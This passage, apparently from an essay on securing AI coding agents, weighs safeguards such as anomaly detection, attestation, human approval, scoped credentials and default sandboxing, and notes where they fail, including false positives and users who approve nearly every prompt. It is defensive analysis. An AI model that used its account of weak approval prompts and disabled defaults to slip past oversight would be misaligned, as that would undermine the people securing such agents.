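Lockouts are worse, because attackers are rare among users. Let $p$ be the share of accounts that attackers control, $d$ the share of those that a detector catches, and $f$ the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged accounts that are innocent is

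$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pd}.$$

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, attackers control 100 of them, and a good detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers, so more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. The provider couldn't justify locking all of them out. Asking them to log in again, or pausing only the risky action, would delay each innocent customer by a minute and still obstruct many attackers.

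OWASP suggests profiling behaviour to detect impersonation, but this can flag legitimate users. A developer who works at midnight from a hotel to fix a broken server looks a lot like an intruder, and locking them out would delay an urgent repair.

The hardest drawback to justify is that owners lose some control over their own machines. If a service accepts requests only from software that can prove it is unmodified, owners who change that software can no longer use the service. This is a fair requirement on a company laptop, since the company owns the machine. But it would stop hobbyists from repairing or studying the agent on their own computers, and might exclude open-source agents that users are free to alter. It would also do little against a malicious account holder, who could give harmful orders to an unmodified agent.

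Goel compares several safeguards for agents hosted in the cloud. Human approval rates high on security but low on the agent's autonomy, and it causes the most delay. Narrowly scoped credentials rate almost as high on security, with less delay and less loss of autonomy. Goel rated the safeguards by judgement, assuming that attackers work through hostile inputs. If the approver may be the attacker, human approval deserves a much lower security rating, and narrowly scoped credentials become the better choice in nearly every respect.

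### Narrow promises and strong defaults

The best argument for a narrow scope is that it lets a vendor be honest about what it protects against. A vendor that promises protection only from hostile outside content can test that promise, fix failures and tell researchers which reports it wants. A narrow scope also avoids giving people false confidence in an infected machine, and it leaves them in charge of their own computers. It requires warnings that people can act on before programs start, such as "this project will start two programs that can read all your files".

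However, warnings only work if the user understands them. Pelaseyed notes that many people who build software with agents have no engineering background and have never thought about scripts that run when a package installs. They ask the agent to set up a project and expect that to be safe. For them, the agent's default behavior matters more than anything in a security policy. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. In practice, this can't mean prompting for every command, because people approve nearly all such prompts.

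A vendor can promise nothing about an infected laptop and still turn on the sandbox by default, keep a stranger's MCP servers off until the user selects them, and preselect "No" in the trust dialog. A narrow promise is weak without such defaults. A new user of OpenCode or OpenClaw who hasn't read its policy gets an agent with no sandbox.

Stronger defaults will annoy some developers, who will turn them off. Developers are most likely to keep the defaults that don't interrupt them. A developer who has to approve forty commands a day will look for the setting that stops the prompts, but may never notice that the cloud key on the laptop now expires every hour and renews automatically after a touch in the morning.
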